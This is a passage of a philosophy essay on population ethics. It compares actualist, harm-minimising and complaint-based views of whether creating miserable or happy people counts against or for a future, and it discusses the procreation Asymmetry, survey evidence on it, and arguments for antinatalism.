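Spencer's example is a choice between creating Misery, who would have a miserable life, and creating Equalmisery, who would be just as miserable. On strong actualism, we ought to create whichever of them we don't create. If we replace Equalmisery with someone whose life would be even worse, strong actualism still implies that, having created Misery, we ought to have created the other person instead. Spencer thinks this is clearly false.

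Nobody could use strong actualism to decide between Empty and Miserable. If the 100 existing people expect to choose Empty, the view implies that they ought to choose Miserable, but if they change their minds, it implies that they ought to choose Empty. In a passage that Spencer quotes, Hare points out that people in this position know before they decide that they will do the wrong thing. Bykvist adds that having a right act available is little comfort, because the act would stop being right if they did it. Hare concludes that we must sometimes take account of how life would have gone for whoever might have existed in your place, even if that person never exists.

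The one-point gain for the existing people helps create this dilemma. In a simpler case of Spencer's, we can create Misery or create nobody, and our choice affects no one else. If we create Misery, strong actualism implies that we have acted wrongly. If we don't, neither option is better or worse for any actual person, so both are permissible. On this view, then, creating Misery is permissible only if we don't do it. Spencer calls this an elusive permission. He rejects such permissions because he thinks whatever makes an act permissible must still be true if we do the act.

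Weak actualism gives better results in the simpler case. Misery's life always counts against creating Misery, so that option is wrong whatever we choose, and creating nobody is permissible. But in the choice between Empty and Miserable, weak actualism implies that both options are wrong. Miserable is wrong because Empty would be far better for the 1,100 people who would exist in Miserable. Empty is wrong because Miserable would be one point better for each of the 100 people who would exist in Empty, and the people who would exist only in Miserable don't count when we evaluate Empty. Gustafsson calls this a prohibition dilemma, as distinct from the variance dilemma that strong actualism leads to, where each option would be wrong if we chose it.

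Spencer proposes a third version, stable actualism. An option passes his test if it is among the best for the people who actually exist and would still be among the best for the people who existed if we chose it. Whenever some option passes, only options that pass are permissible. This rules out creating Misery when we could create nobody. In our example neither Empty nor Miserable passes, so we need another rule. Spencer considers a hardline rule, on which both options are wrong, and a rule on which we should minimise regret. The regret of an option is the difference between its value and the value of the best option, as measured by the interests of the people who would exist if we chose it. If we add up welfare to get these values, then

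regret of Empty = 5,100 − 5,000 = 100

regret of Miserable = 5,000 − (−44,900) = 49,900

and we ought to choose Empty. Spencer admits that he isn't sure whether there is a plausible way to complete stable actualism, but thinks that either rule is better than strong actualism.

Gustafsson raises a different objection, which arises even when everyone would be happy. Suppose we can either stop now, leaving Alice alone at welfare level 2, or go on to a second choice. There we could either add Bob, with Alice at 1 and Bob at 7, or leave Alice alone at 3. We know that we would add Bob if we got that far. Bob would then be actual, so adding him would be right on a view that totals the welfare of actual people, because 8 is more than 3. But in fact we stop at the first choice. Alice is then the only actual person, and going on would have left her at 1, so stopping is also right on this view. By following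 the view at each step, we leave Alice alone at 2 when we could have left her alone at 3. Gustafsson shows that actualists can't escape problems of this kind by choosing the best complete plan instead of predicting their own later choices.

### Losses in the futures where people exist

In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) rejects actualism and holds that merely possible people matter as much as actual people. A person suffers a loss in a future if some other available future is better for that person. On Roberts's view, the loss counts against a future only if the person exists in that future at some time. Thornley calls this view variabilism, Roberts's name for it in earlier work.

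Roberts's example is a third child whom she could have had but didn't. She accepts that a happy life would have been better for this child than never existing, so the child has a loss in the actual world. But that loss doesn't count, because the child never exists there. If she had had the child and the child's life had gone worse than it could have, that loss would have counted in full. In practice, she says, we don't have to have children, but if we do, we should make things better for them rather than worse.

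We can put numbers on these losses. For a person i who exists in an outcome X, let the harm to i be the amount by which i's welfare in X falls short of the best that any available outcome Y offers i:

hᵢ(X) = max wᵢ(Y) − wᵢ(X)

Here wᵢ(Y) is i's welfare in Y, which Roberts sets to zero if i doesn't exist in Y. The total harm in X is the sum of hᵢ(X) over everyone who exists in X. If the only options are Empty and Miserable, the results are as follows.

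| Future | Harm to each existing person | Harm to each new person | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 51 − 50 = 1 | No new people exist | 100 |
| Miserable | 51 − 51 = 0 | 0 − (−50) = 50 | 50,000 |

If we have to minimise total harm, we must choose Empty. Miserable's total harm is 100 higher than its regret on Spencer's rule, because we subtracted the existing people's gain of 100 points when calculating regret. We don't subtract it from total harm, since a gain for one person doesn't reduce the harm to another.

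Roberts's restriction makes no difference to this comparison. The 1,000 people would have had miserable lives, so they lose nothing by not existing in Empty, and there are no losses for the restriction to exclude. The restriction matters when we compare Empty with Good. Each of the 1,000 happy people loses 80 points in Empty, which would add up to 80,000 points of harm if those losses counted. On Roberts's view, these losses don't count, so in a choice between just these two futures, neither contains any harm that matters.

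Arrhenius discusses a proposal by Julian Savulescu that also treats being worse off than one could have been as a legitimate complaint, but takes everyone's welfare into account as well. The 1,000 people in Good would therefore count in Good's favour, as they do on soft comparativism. A view that only minimises harm leaves out total welfare, so on that view we have no reason to create happy people.

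Variabilism doesn't imply that we should minimise total harm. Thornley points out that it specifies which harms are morally significant but not how they bear on our obligations. Roberts allows the welfare numbers in one of her examples to represent only an ordering, in which case we couldn't add them up. Minimising total harm also has a disturbing consequence. If Miserable contained only one new person, at −50, it would contain 50 points of harm and Empty would still contain 100, so we would have to create a person with a miserable life to give one more point each to 100 people who are already doing well. The total view has the same implication, because total welfare would be 5,050 in Miserable and 5,000 in Empty. To avoid this implication, someone could give extra weight to severe harms, or deny that trivial losses to many people can ever be worse, taken together, than one miserable life.

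The case for restricting which losses count, rather than which people count, is that we then consider everyone who suffers in a future when we evaluate it, no matter when they are born or whether they would have existed anyway. It also doesn't matter whether the future is actual, so the harm in Miserable is 50,000 whether or not we choose it. Critics may suspect that Roberts has picked out the losses that give her the verdicts she wants. She replies that the distinction isn't arbitrary, because the losses people bear while they exist and suffer are at least plausibly different from losses that consist only in never existing. It is still strange that a person could matter fully and yet have a large loss that doesn't matter at all.

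### Which views condemn Miserable

We can test the views further by removing the one-point gain, so that the existing people have a welfare level of 50 in both futures.

| View | If the existing people gain from Miserable | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism and necessitarianism | Miserable is better | The futures are equally good |
| Strong actualism | Whichever we choose is wrong | Miserable is wrong only if we choose it |
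| Weak actualism | Both are wrong | Miserable is wrong |
| Stable actualism with the regret rule | Miserable is wrong | Miserable is wrong |
| Asymmetric necessitarianism | Miserable is worse | Miserable is worse |
| Soft comparativism, with k below 500 | Miserable is worse | Miserable is worse |
| Minimising total harm | Miserable is wrong | Miserable is wrong |

Weak actualism gives the right answer as long as nobody benefits from the suffering. That offers little reassurance, because people who bring about a terrible future will usually have expected to gain from it. The views in the last four rows condemn Miserable in both cases. They all give weight to the suffering of people whose existence depends on our choice, so their defenders can't say that such people are none of our concern.

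Minimising harm has an advantage over the other three. It gives no weight to happy lives, unlike soft comparativism, and it doesn't need a special exception for miserable people or a separate rule for cases where every option fails. All the harm in Miserable is harm to someone who exists there. But anyone who accepts this view must either say that existing is worse for the sufferers than never existing, or count a life below the neutral level as a harm in itself. They must also defend ignoring what happy people lose by never existing. Because we measure harm against the best available alternative, a new option can also change how much harm a future contains even if everyone's life in that future stays the same.

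## Why miserable lives count against a future when happy lives do not count for it

In our example, someone who holds a person-affecting view will usually want to claim that the 1,000 people at −50 give us a duty not to choose Miserable when we could choose Empty, but that the 1,000 people at 80 give us no duty to choose Good when we could choose Empty. These claims apply the two halves of the Asymmetry. It is hard to explain both at once, though either is easy to defend alone. A view that ignores people whose existence depends on our choice explains why we needn't choose Good, and a view that counts everyone explains why we mustn't choose Miserable.

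### From Narveson to Bader's dilemma

Defending both claims in 1967, Narveson argued that when we decide against having a child because the child would be miserable, we reason about a population that includes the child. We can't defend a duty to have a happy child this way, because if we don't have the child, no such population exists. McMahan's *Problems of Population Theory* (1981) named the pair of claims. In his version, the fact that a person's life would be worse than no life is a strong moral reason not to bring that person into existence, while the fact that it would be worth living is at most a relatively weak reason to do so.

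A weak reason to create each of a trillion happy lives might add up to a strong one. Bader therefore makes the strict claim that we have no reason at all to create a happy life. He notes that a mere permission not to create happy people would be easier to explain, because morality might allow us to put our own lives first. A couple could decline to have a happy child because raising one is hard work. But this can't explain why we may choose Empty over Good, since the existing people are at 50 in both and would be no worse off if we chose Good.

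Bader presents the problem as a dilemma. An impersonal view values a life by whether it makes the world better or worse, rather than by whether it is good or bad for anyone in particular. If miserable lives make the world worse, happy lives should make it better. A person-affecting view on which existence and nonexistence are incomparable can explain why happy lives don't count for a future, but it implies that miserable lives shouldn't count against one either.

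| | Impersonal view | Person-affecting view | The Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy life | Reason to create | No reason to create | No reason to create |
| Miserable life | Reason not to create | No reason not to create | Reason not to create |

McMahan had found a version of this problem in Narveson's own person-affecting theory. Narveson held that conceiving a child neither benefits nor harms the child, but he also said we should count the disadvantage to the new person when deciding whether to add to the population. If conception can't harm the child, there is no such disadvantage to count. If the disadvantage is just that the world contains more misery, the theory is no longer person-affecting.

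Bader thinks the asymmetry is easier to explain on a person-affecting view than on an impersonal one. Defenders of a person-affecting view need to find an extra reason against creating miserable people, and not every reason has to come from the value of outcomes. Defenders of an impersonal view need to explain why we have no reason to create a happy life that would make the world better. This is only as hard as Bader suggests if better outcomes always give us reasons. As we saw, Pummer denies that they ever require us to do anything.

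### Complaints

Pummer isolates the two claims with a pair of cases. In Happy Eve, you can press a button that creates Eve, who will have sixty years of happiness and no suffering, without making anyone else better or worse off. In Miserable Zeke, the button creates Zeke, who will have sixty years of suffering and no happiness. If you don't create Eve, there is no Eve to object, but if you create Zeke, there is much to object to from his point of view, whether or not he can say so.

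Narveson claimed that duties must always be duties to someone. McMahan points out that this undermines the duty not to have a miserable child, because if we fulfil that duty, there is nobody to whom we owed it. Narveson needed a different claim, that whenever we violate a duty, we wrong someone. Violating a supposed duty to create Eve, who would be happy, would wrong nobody, so there is no such duty, whereas violating the duty not to create Zeke, who would be miserable, wrongs Zeke.

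Jonathan Bennett proposed a rule with the same structure: whether we are obliged to do something depends only on the welfare of the people who would exist if we didn't do it. Eve wouldn't exist if we didn't create her, so her happiness can't oblige us to create her. But Zeke would exist if we didn't refrain from creating him, so his misery can oblige us to refrain. Bennett supported the rule by arguing that it makes no sense to talk about the welfare of a person who is never actual. McMahan replies that this argument counts against the rule, because when we approve of a decision not to create Zeke, we are taking account of the misery of someone who is never actual.

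Given McMahan's reply, a defender of complaints shouldn't use Bennett's argument. A better claim is that we can think about people who never exist but can wrong only those who do. The defender must also accept that existence can be bad for someone, though not necessarily worse than never existing, since a complaint could rest on the kind of noncomparative harm that Parfit described.

Bader is suspicious of explanations that appeal to a right not to be created. Before Zeke exists, nobody holds the right, and once he exists, it is too late to respect it. A complaint avoids this problem because it only has to exist if we do the act. The child who cut her foot on the hiker's glass had no rights when the hiker left it there, but she has a complaint now.

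Bader also worries that such a right will be hard to weigh against benefits to other people. To weigh it, we need to know how large Zeke's complaint is. L. W. Sumner thought that conception is responsible for only a fraction of the welfare in a person's life, just as each of 100 voters is responsible for a hundredth of a victory that needed all 100 votes. McMahan objects that losing any one of those votes would lose the whole election. If we don't conceive a wretched child, we prevent all of the child's misery, so we should weigh all of it against the benefits to others. In Miserable, then, 1,000 people can each complain about a life at −50, whereas in Empty only the 100 existing people can complain, each about missing out on one point.

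### Reasons that depend on existence

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, proposes that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. He blames the difficulty on the idea that well-being is something to promote, which would make creating a happy person and making an existing person happy two ways of getting more of it. He compares procreation with promising. We have a reason to keep any promise we make, so we have a reason not to make a promise that we are going to break, but this doesn't give us a reason to make promises in order to keep them.

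*Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Bykvist and Campbell 2025) describes the account as combining a wide-scope conditional principle with two rules of inference. Wide scope means that our reason applies to the whole conditional "if this person exists, the person has a good life". We therefore have a reason to avoid making the conditional false, which we can do either by giving the person a good life or by not creating the person. If we had a reason to give people good lives only once they existed, it would come too late to count against creating Zeke.

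| Choice | Counterpart in promising | Is the conditional true? |
|---|---|---|
| Create Eve | Make a promise and keep it | Yes |
| Create Zeke | Make a promise and break it | No |
| Create nobody | Make no promise | Yes |

Creating Eve and creating nobody do equally well by the principle, so it gives us no reason to prefer either. Only creating Zeke goes against it. The account gets this result without claiming that existing is better or worse for someone than never existing. Bykvist and Campbell, who examine the account critically, consider it more plausible than earlier ones.

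A lot depends on whether good lives are like kept promises. Gregory Kavka used a similar comparison in the volume that McMahan was reviewing. He argued that we shouldn't add people if this would stop us from doing as well as we could for those who exist, just as someone who has already made a promise, and can keep only one, shouldn't make another. But Kavka also thought that creating extra happy people has value. McMahan replied that the comparison then breaks down, because nobody thinks we have similarly weighty reasons to make extra promises. Frick avoids this inconsistency by denying that we have such reasons to create extra happy people either. His opponents believe that we do, so they can agree with everything he says about promises and conclude that promising is a poor model for creating people.

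Aaron (2022) argues in detail that the proposed analogies fail. He also rejects Frick's argument that we have no reason to create happy people if reasons of beneficence are reasons to act for people's sake. He thinks the failure of these defences makes it less plausible that we have no such reason. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, nevertheless offers his own explanation of the Asymmetry. *Against Conditional Beneficence* traces the problem to a confusion between reasons directed at an individual and reasons conditional on an individual's existence. The couple from section two, who decide against a child because the child's life would be short and agonising, act for the sake of someone who never exists. If that makes sense, it is hard to see why another couple couldn't have a child partly for the child's own sake. So although we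 should care about people, and not about welfare in the abstract, it doesn't follow that our reasons are conditional on people's existence.

Frick also has to say how good a life must be to make the conditional true. Setting the threshold at the neutral level gives us the Asymmetry, while a higher threshold also gives us a reason not to create some people whose lives would be good. Pummer tests a threshold of fifty years of happiness with a case in which opening your fridge to get a slice of watermelon will cause Amy to appear, fully grown, somewhere remote. She will have one moderately happy day, with nothing sad or boring in it, and then die peacefully. Pummer thinks it is permissible to open the fridge. If he is right, the threshold can't be far above neutral, or at least the reason to meet it must be weak. We can't infer this from the comparison with promising, so Frick needs another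 argument for putting the threshold at neutral, as the Asymmetry requires.

### Requiring and permitting reasons

Pummer accepts the explanation from complaints and builds it into a theory of how reasons combine. He illustrates the difference between requiring and permitting reasons with a boulder that is about to crush a stranger. If you can block the boulder by pressing a button that raises a wall, you have a requiring reason to save the stranger and no opposing reason, so it would be wrong not to. If you can stop it only by putting your legs in its path, the requiring reason is just as strong, but you also have a permitting reason to keep your legs. This makes it permissible not to save the stranger, but it doesn't make saving them wrong. If saving the stranger would only muddy your shoes, you would also have a permitting reason not to, but it would be far too weak to make that permissible.

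Pummer then defines wrongness in terms of both kinds of reason. An act is wrong exactly when there is an alternative that we have an overall requiring reason to do instead, and the permitting reasons in favour of the act over that alternative aren't strong enough. He makes three claims about creating people:

1. We have a requiring reason not to create lives insofar as they contain suffering, and it gets stronger as the suffering increases.
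2. We have no requiring reason to create lives insofar as they contain happiness.
3. We have a permitting reason to create lives insofar as they contain happiness, and this also gets stronger as the happiness increases.

It follows that creating Zeke is wrong, because his suffering gives you a requiring reason against it and he would have no happiness that could make it permissible. In Eve's case there are no requiring reasons either way, so you may create her or not. Her happiness still counts in favour of creating her, since she would have cause to be grateful, but Pummer thinks it wouldn't be unkind or irrational to ignore it. His version of the Asymmetry is therefore milder than Bader's, on which happiness gives us no reason of any kind to create people.

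Permitting reasons are also needed because nearly every life contains some suffering, and without them the first two claims would make it wrong to have almost any child. If the people in Good have ordinary troubles, those troubles still give us requiring reasons to choose Empty, while their happiness can only make it permissible to choose Good. Teruji Thomas's similar view, which Pummer discusses, avoids this asymmetry by basing reasons on a person's overall welfare, so that someone with a welfare level of 80 gives us no requiring reason either way. Pummer prefers to count suffering separately because it helps him with the non-identity problem.

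Pummer doesn't think happiness matters less than suffering in general. If you can create Amy with either forty or sixty years of happiness, he thinks it would be wrong to choose forty, because Amy would exist and could complain that you left her worse off than she could have been. But if you don't create Eve, nobody can complain about the sixty happy years she would have had, because nobody exists to go without them.

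Pummer's view clearly favours Empty over Miserable if the new lives contain little or no happiness. We have a weak requiring reason to choose Miserable, since the existing people could complain about losing a point each if we chose Empty, but a far stronger requiring reason not to create so much suffering. But because the view is purely deontic, it doesn't imply that Miserable would be a worse future.

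### Bader's argument from shortening

Bader tries to derive a reason against creating miserable people from comparisons within a life. Recall that some lives, such as Zeke's, would always be better if they ended sooner. Imagine an agent who can end Zeke's life at any moment, and who always does so when an earlier end would be better. Three claims can't all be true:

1. Zeke's life begins, and so exists at some time after its starting boundary.
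2. For every time in his life, there is an earlier time at which it would have been better for the life to stop.
3. The agent stops the life whenever stopping would be better.

The agent would have stopped Zeke's life before any time at which he could be alive, so the life can't begin. Bader concludes that adding Zeke is inconsistent with being committed to doing what would be better for him at each moment. He generalises this into a consistency constraint, on which we shouldn't perform an action if we should prevent all of its effects. Adding Eve doesn't violate the constraint, because her life gets better over time. But this only means that we shouldn't cut her life short if we start it, which isn't a reason to start it.

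A miserable life can start well, for example by reaching 10 points in childhood before falling to −50 by the end. Our agent would let this life reach its peak, so there is no contradiction in adding it. Bader offers a weaker constraint that rules out adding it. At each moment, the agent can only stop the life or let it run to the end. Stopping at any point would be better than ending at −50, so the agent would always have stopped earlier. Bader also describes a finer-grained version of the Asymmetry, on which we should be neutral about adding such a life and have a reason only against extending it beyond its peak. But the weaker constraint is more useful for real decisions, because nobody can choose to create just the childhood.

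Bader lets us weigh the effects on other people, so the constraint is not as absolute as it seems. We ask whether shortening the miserable lives would still be better once we include what others would lose. If the misery in Miserable is evenly spread, cutting each new life in half would save 25,000 points, and cutting them shorter would save more. The existing people could lose 100 points at most, so we shouldn't choose Miserable. But if the existing people would gain enough, the reason against creating the miserable people could disappear.

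The argument relies on some unusual assumptions. One is that there is no shortest possible life, because otherwise the sequence of cuts would end with a very short life instead of no life. Bader suggests that even if lives can be instantaneous, misery can't. The argument also explains what is wrong with creating Zeke by appeal to what an agent would do if they could stop a life's effects at every moment, and no such agent is possible. Bader replies that the underlying explanation is what makes Zeke's life bad, namely that it is better the sooner it ends. But most of us would think Zeke's suffering is reason enough not to create him, without considering an infinite series of interruptions.

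### Why isn't happiness good for the person created?

Zeke's suffering matters because it is bad for Zeke. By the same reasoning, Eve's happiness would be good for Eve, so it should count in favour of creating her. Timothy Sprigge raised this objection against Narveson. If creating a miserable child gives the child cause to complain, creating a happy child gives the child cause to be grateful, and Narveson hadn't explained why only the complaint matters.

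Pummer can agree that Eve would be grateful. He holds that an act is wrong only if somebody has a complaint about it, and gratitude for one act isn't a complaint about its alternative. We rarely notice the difference because the two usually go together for existing people. A drowning child would be grateful if you saved her and would have a serious complaint if you didn't. Eve would be grateful if you created her, but nobody would have a complaint if you didn't. So someone who holds this view doesn't need to say that happiness matters less than suffering.

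This seems a good answer to the question of duty, though it won't persuade anyone who thinks an act can be wrong without wronging anybody. Parfit, for example, believed that people who chose to live for a thousand years and let human history end with them would be acting wrongly, even though they would wrong nobody.

Bader instead thinks that we harm people by creating them if their lives fall below the neutral level, but never benefit people by creating them, however good their lives are. He argues that there is a level nobody should be below, since we shouldn't create people whose lives would be miserable, but no level that every possible person should reach, since we have no reason to create all the happy people we could. This fits the Asymmetry, but only because Bader has used the Asymmetry to set the baseline. Someone who thinks we do have a reason to create Eve will say that creating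 her benefits her.

In *Two Asymmetries in Population and General Normative Ethics*, Rozas (2021) argues that suffering counts for more than happiness, no matter who experiences it. He imagines one couple who would be slightly worse off if they had a happy child, and another who would be better off if they had a child whose life would be short and full of suffering. Most people think that the first couple needn't have the child and that the second couple shouldn't. Having the second child still seems wrong even if the couple would gain more happiness than the child would suffer, and the total view can't explain why.

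Giving extra weight to suffering doesn't yield the Asymmetry by itself. Suppose each point of suffering counts ten times as much as a point of happiness. The 1,000 happy people in Good still make it 80,000 points better than Empty, so we still have a reason to create them. Rozas recognises that some views of this kind give us reasons to create happy people, so to get the strict Asymmetry he turns to views on which we have no reason to promote happiness at all. But then we also have no reason to make existing people happier when they aren't suffering, which gives up the half of Narveson's slogan that everyone accepted.

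The objection is harder to answer if we want to say that Miserable is worse than Empty, not just that choosing it is wrong. If Miserable is worse because the new lives are bad for the people who live them, it seems that Good must be better than Empty because its new lives are good for the people who live them. Complaints don't help, since they apply only to acts. If Miserable came about through a natural process that nobody could have influenced, there would be no act to complain about, but it would still seem terrible that it happened. A person-affecting theorist who wants to say so without also saying that Good is better than Empty needs a claim about value, such as Nebel's view that misery is worse for a person than never existing while happiness is not better, or Roberts's view about which losses count.

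### Whether people accept the Asymmetry

McMahan wrote that common sense approves of the Asymmetry, and philosophers who defend it often rely on its being intuitive. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested whether people find it intuitive, as part of nine experiments with 5,776 participants. The table shows results from four of the experiments, which recruited people online in the United States. The effect size d is the number of standard deviations between the average answer and the neutral answer.

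| Study | Participants analysed | Average answer | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: share who must be happy for a world to be positive overall, with extreme happiness and suffering | 474 | About 75% | 1.50 |
| 1b: the same, with both extreme | 356 in all | 72% | 1.11 |
| 1b: the same, with both mild | (included above) | 65% | 1.00 |
| 1c: the same, with both mild and explicitly equal in intensity | 278 in all | 62% | 0.93 |
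| 2a: adding one extremely happy person | 157 | 5.06 on a scale of 1 to 7 | 1.07 |
| 2a: adding one extremely unhappy person | (the same 157) | 3.08 on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.75 |

In the first three studies, participants considered worlds of 1,000 people. In Study 1a, the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people as if they were being tortured, so participants may have thought the suffering was more intense. To deal with this, Study 1c required participants to accept that an hour of the good experience and an hour of the bad one would cancel out for the people who had them. On average they still wanted about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering, although the most common answer was 51% happy people. This suggests that many people give some extra weight to suffering, as Rozas does, but it doesn't show that they accept the Asymmetry.

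Study 2a tested the Asymmetry more directly. Participants imagined a world of a million people at the neutral level and rated how much better or worse adding one person would make it, where 4 meant equally good. They thought an extremely happy person would make it better and an extremely unhappy person would make it worse by about the same amount; the difference was not statistically significant (d = 0.13, p = 0.22). They even thought adding a neutral person would make it slightly better (4.23, d = 0.35). The researchers hadn't preregistered the study, and they hadn't based its sample size on a power calculation, so it could easily have missed a small asymmetry. Study 2b, with 402 more Americans, gave the happy and unhappy cases to different people and varied whether the existing world was empty or full. Participants again thought it good to add happy people and bad to add unhappy ones.

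An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, points the same way. Spears asked people about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought both the child's possible happiness and possible suffering were morally relevant, while only 15% thought the suffering was relevant but the happiness wasn't. In another of his studies, 69% preferred a smaller population with bad lives to a larger one, while only 35% preferred a larger population with good lives to a smaller one. That looks more like an asymmetry, but some participants were worried about overpopulation.

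It is hard to get people to consider only the new person's welfare. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, the researchers' post about their work, points out that participants may have been thinking about the new person's parents or the rest of society. Someone who thinks happy people are good company and miserable people are a burden could give the answers in Study 2a and still accept the Asymmetry. The wording also matters, because participants in Study 2a were asked whether the world would be better, and someone can believe it would be without believing anyone has a duty to make it so. When the same researchers asked 172 people in a pilot study about pushing a button to create a new world, the median participant wanted 1,000 happy people for every 10 who generally suffered.

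The results count most heavily against the strict claim that a life's happiness gives us no reason to create it. They are easier to reconcile with Pummer's view that the child's happiness counts in favour of having the child but doesn't oblige the couple to. There is much less disagreement about the other half of the Asymmetry, as participants in Study 2a thought the world would be worse with even one extremely unhappy person added to a million others.

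## Futures that mix happy and miserable lives, or risk them

In Good, every new person is happy, and in Miserable, every new person is miserable. Real populations contain both. Suppose that one of the 1,000 new people in Good has a welfare level of −50 instead of 80, and call the resulting future Mixed. The 100 existing people are at 50, just as they are in Empty and Good, so total welfare is

5,000 + (999 × 80) − 50 = 84,870,

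which is only 130 less than in Good.

Someone who accepts the Asymmetry might evaluate Mixed by counting the one person's misery and leaving out everyone else's happiness. That gives Mixed a score of 4,950 and Empty a score of 5,000. Asymmetric necessitarianism works this way. Minimising total harm has the same implication, because the miserable person's 50 points are the only harm in either future. Even if Mixed had a trillion happy people, the one miserable life would still lead us to choose Empty.

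### Two arguments for antinatalism

Any large population will include some people with miserable lives, so this reasoning condemns almost every real future in which people go on having children. *Do not go gentle* (Mogensen 2021) quotes a 2004 passage in which Holtug draws that conclusion. In Holtug's example, we can either continue the human race or let it die out by having no children, and we would be equally happy either way. If we continue it, a few of our billions of descendants would surely be miserable. Holtug argues that extinction would then be better according to the Asymmetry, because the misery of those few counts against creating them, while the happiness of the rest does not count in favor of creating them.

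Benatar's argument is about the good and bad within a single life. He thinks the suffering in a life makes existing worse for that person than never existing, whereas the happiness is no advantage over never existing. Since everyone suffers at some time, he concludes that coming into existence is always a net harm. His argument would count against even Good if its people ever had a headache, while Holtug's applies only if at least one life is miserable overall.

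Hallich (2022), in *David Benatarʼs Argument from Asymmetry*, gives a qualified defence of Benatar and points out that the argument leaves open whether the harm is minor or grave. Benatar argues separately that our lives are much worse than we usually think. If that is right, people we would score at 80 may really be below zero, and Good may really be a version of Miserable. Good would then be a bad future on the total view too, even without an asymmetry. The replies below don't affect this second argument, because it is about how high people's welfare is.

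### Adding something bad to something neutral

Mogensen argues that Holtug's conclusion doesn't follow even if the Asymmetry is true as a claim about which outcomes are better. Holtug's argument relies on what Frick calls the Decomposition Principle, that if one outcome differs from another in one bad way and one neutral way, it must be worse. Whether this seemingly obvious principle is true depends on what "neutral" means.

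Suppose neutrality means that adding a happy person leaves the outcome exactly as good as before. If one person exists at welfare level 5, adding a second person at 5 would not change the outcome's value, and neither would adding that second person at 6. The two larger outcomes would then be equally good, although the second person is better off in one of them and nobody is worse off. Defenders of the Asymmetry should therefore say that an outcome with an extra happy person is neither better nor worse than the original, nor exactly as good. Broome showed that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", meaning that it can cancel out something bad. Mogensen uses three outcomes to apply the point to miserable lives.

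| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | doesn't exist | doesn't exist |
| Q | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 5 | −1 | 5 |

R seems better than Q, because the third person gains 4 points and the second loses only 2. P isn't better than Q, because Q only adds two good lives to P. If P were better than R, it would also be better than Q, since R is better than Q. So P isn't better than R, even though R only adds one good life and one miserable one to P.

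The same argument applies to Mixed. Imagine a modest future in which its 1,000 new people are all at 1. In Mixed, 999 of them have 79 points more than that and one has 51 points less, so Mixed seems better than the modest future. Empty isn't better than the modest future, so it isn't better than Mixed either. The argument doesn't show that Empty is no better than Miserable, because any future in which the same 1,000 people had good lives would be better than Miserable.

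However, greedy neutrality may let too much misery be offset. If we compare futures containing the same people by their total welfare, the argument works whenever the new people's total is above zero. With 385 people at 80 and 615 at −50, the total is 50, so Empty wouldn't be better than a future in which most of the new people are miserable. Someone who finds this unacceptable can give more weight to losses that leave a person miserable. Someone who thinks that no gains to happy people could make up for such a loss will deny that R is better than Q. Mogensen claims only that ranking R above Q is plausible and consistent with the Asymmetry, which is enough to show that the Asymmetry doesn't imply antinatalism by itself.

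Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that greediness also cancels out good things. In Mediocre, the existing people are one point better off than in Empty, and the 1,000 new people are at 5. We might expect a defender of the Asymmetry to call Mediocre better than Empty, since it contains a benefit and some neutral additions. But a future with the same 1,100 people all at 50 would be better than Mediocre, because it would have more welfare, equally distributed. That future only adds happy lives to Empty, so it isn't better than Empty, which means Mediocre isn't either. Defenders of the Asymmetry who reply to Holtug in this way may therefore find it hard to say that human survival is better than extinction, even if it has other benefits and everyone in the future is happy.

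Broome keeps the Decomposition Principle and concludes that adding happy people isn't neutral. Frick once rejected the principle, but in 2022 he suggested that the ranking of outcomes can depend on which options are available. For instance, creating someone with welfare 1 might be unjust, and so worse than creating nobody, only if we could have shared welfare equally with that person instead. Mogensen replies that the outcomes could come about without anyone choosing among them. It is hard to see why their ranking should change when somebody gets a choice.

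The reply to Benatar is similar. Suppose one life has 1 point of happiness in each of two periods and no suffering, while another has 5 points in one period and −1 in the other. Benatar accepts that a life without suffering is no worse than never existing. The second life seems better than the first, because the extra happiness more than makes up for the mild suffering. So the second life can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it can ever be better for someone to accept some pain for the sake of greater happiness later, as people do when they go to the dentist.

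### What other people's happiness can justify

Choosing Mixed might wrong the miserable person even if Mixed isn't worse than Empty. Pummer tests this with Happy & Miserable, a case in which pressing a button creates two people. Albert will have sixty years of happiness and no suffering, and Zara will have six months of suffering and no happiness. Pummer expects many of us to think pressing the button would be wrong, even if we would willingly create one person who has both the sixty years and the six months. Zara, unlike that person, has no happiness of her own to make up for her suffering, and she gets nothing from Albert's.

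This might suggest that happiness can only justify suffering in the same life. Pummer calls the result Different-Lives Antinatalism and rejects it. He thinks we may press a button that would create billions of very happy people on a distant planet and one person whose life is just barely miserable. On his view, the billions' happiness is a permitting reason, which can make the act permissible without making it required. He adds that happiness does more to justify suffering when both belong to the same person.

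Pummer then replaces the barely miserable person with Zeke, who suffers for sixty years. He suspects that creating Zeke is still permissible if it is an unavoidable side effect of creating billions of very happy people, but he admits that this is more controversial. William James, by contrast, imagined millions of people kept permanently happy on condition that one lost soul lived a life of lonely torture, and thought it would be hideous to enjoy happiness on those terms. Pummer does think that creating Zeke is impermissible if the others would be only marginally happy, no matter how many there are.

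Pummer compares this to other cases in which one person's interests conflict with those of many. But in those cases, the many usually lose something if we side with the one. If we choose Empty over Mixed, the 999 happy people never exist, and on Pummer's own view they have no complaint about that. The miserable person could fairly ask why anyone should suffer so that people who would otherwise have had no complaint can be happy. Pummer can answer that an act gets some support from the gratitude of the people it benefits, and that enough support can make it permissible. This explains how mixed populations could be permissible, but it doesn't tell us how to weigh happy lives against miserable ones, so we can't tell whether 999 happy people are enough to make Mixed permissible.

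Joe Horton's theory gives a definite answer. As Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, restates it, an option is permissible if nobody can reasonably object to it. Leaving aside people who have consented, someone who exists in option A can reasonably object to it if there is an alternative B such that:

1. B is better for this person than A.
2. The people who exist in A would have more welfare in total in B, with nonexistence counting as zero.
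3. B contains more total welfare than A.
4. Nobody can reasonably object to B.

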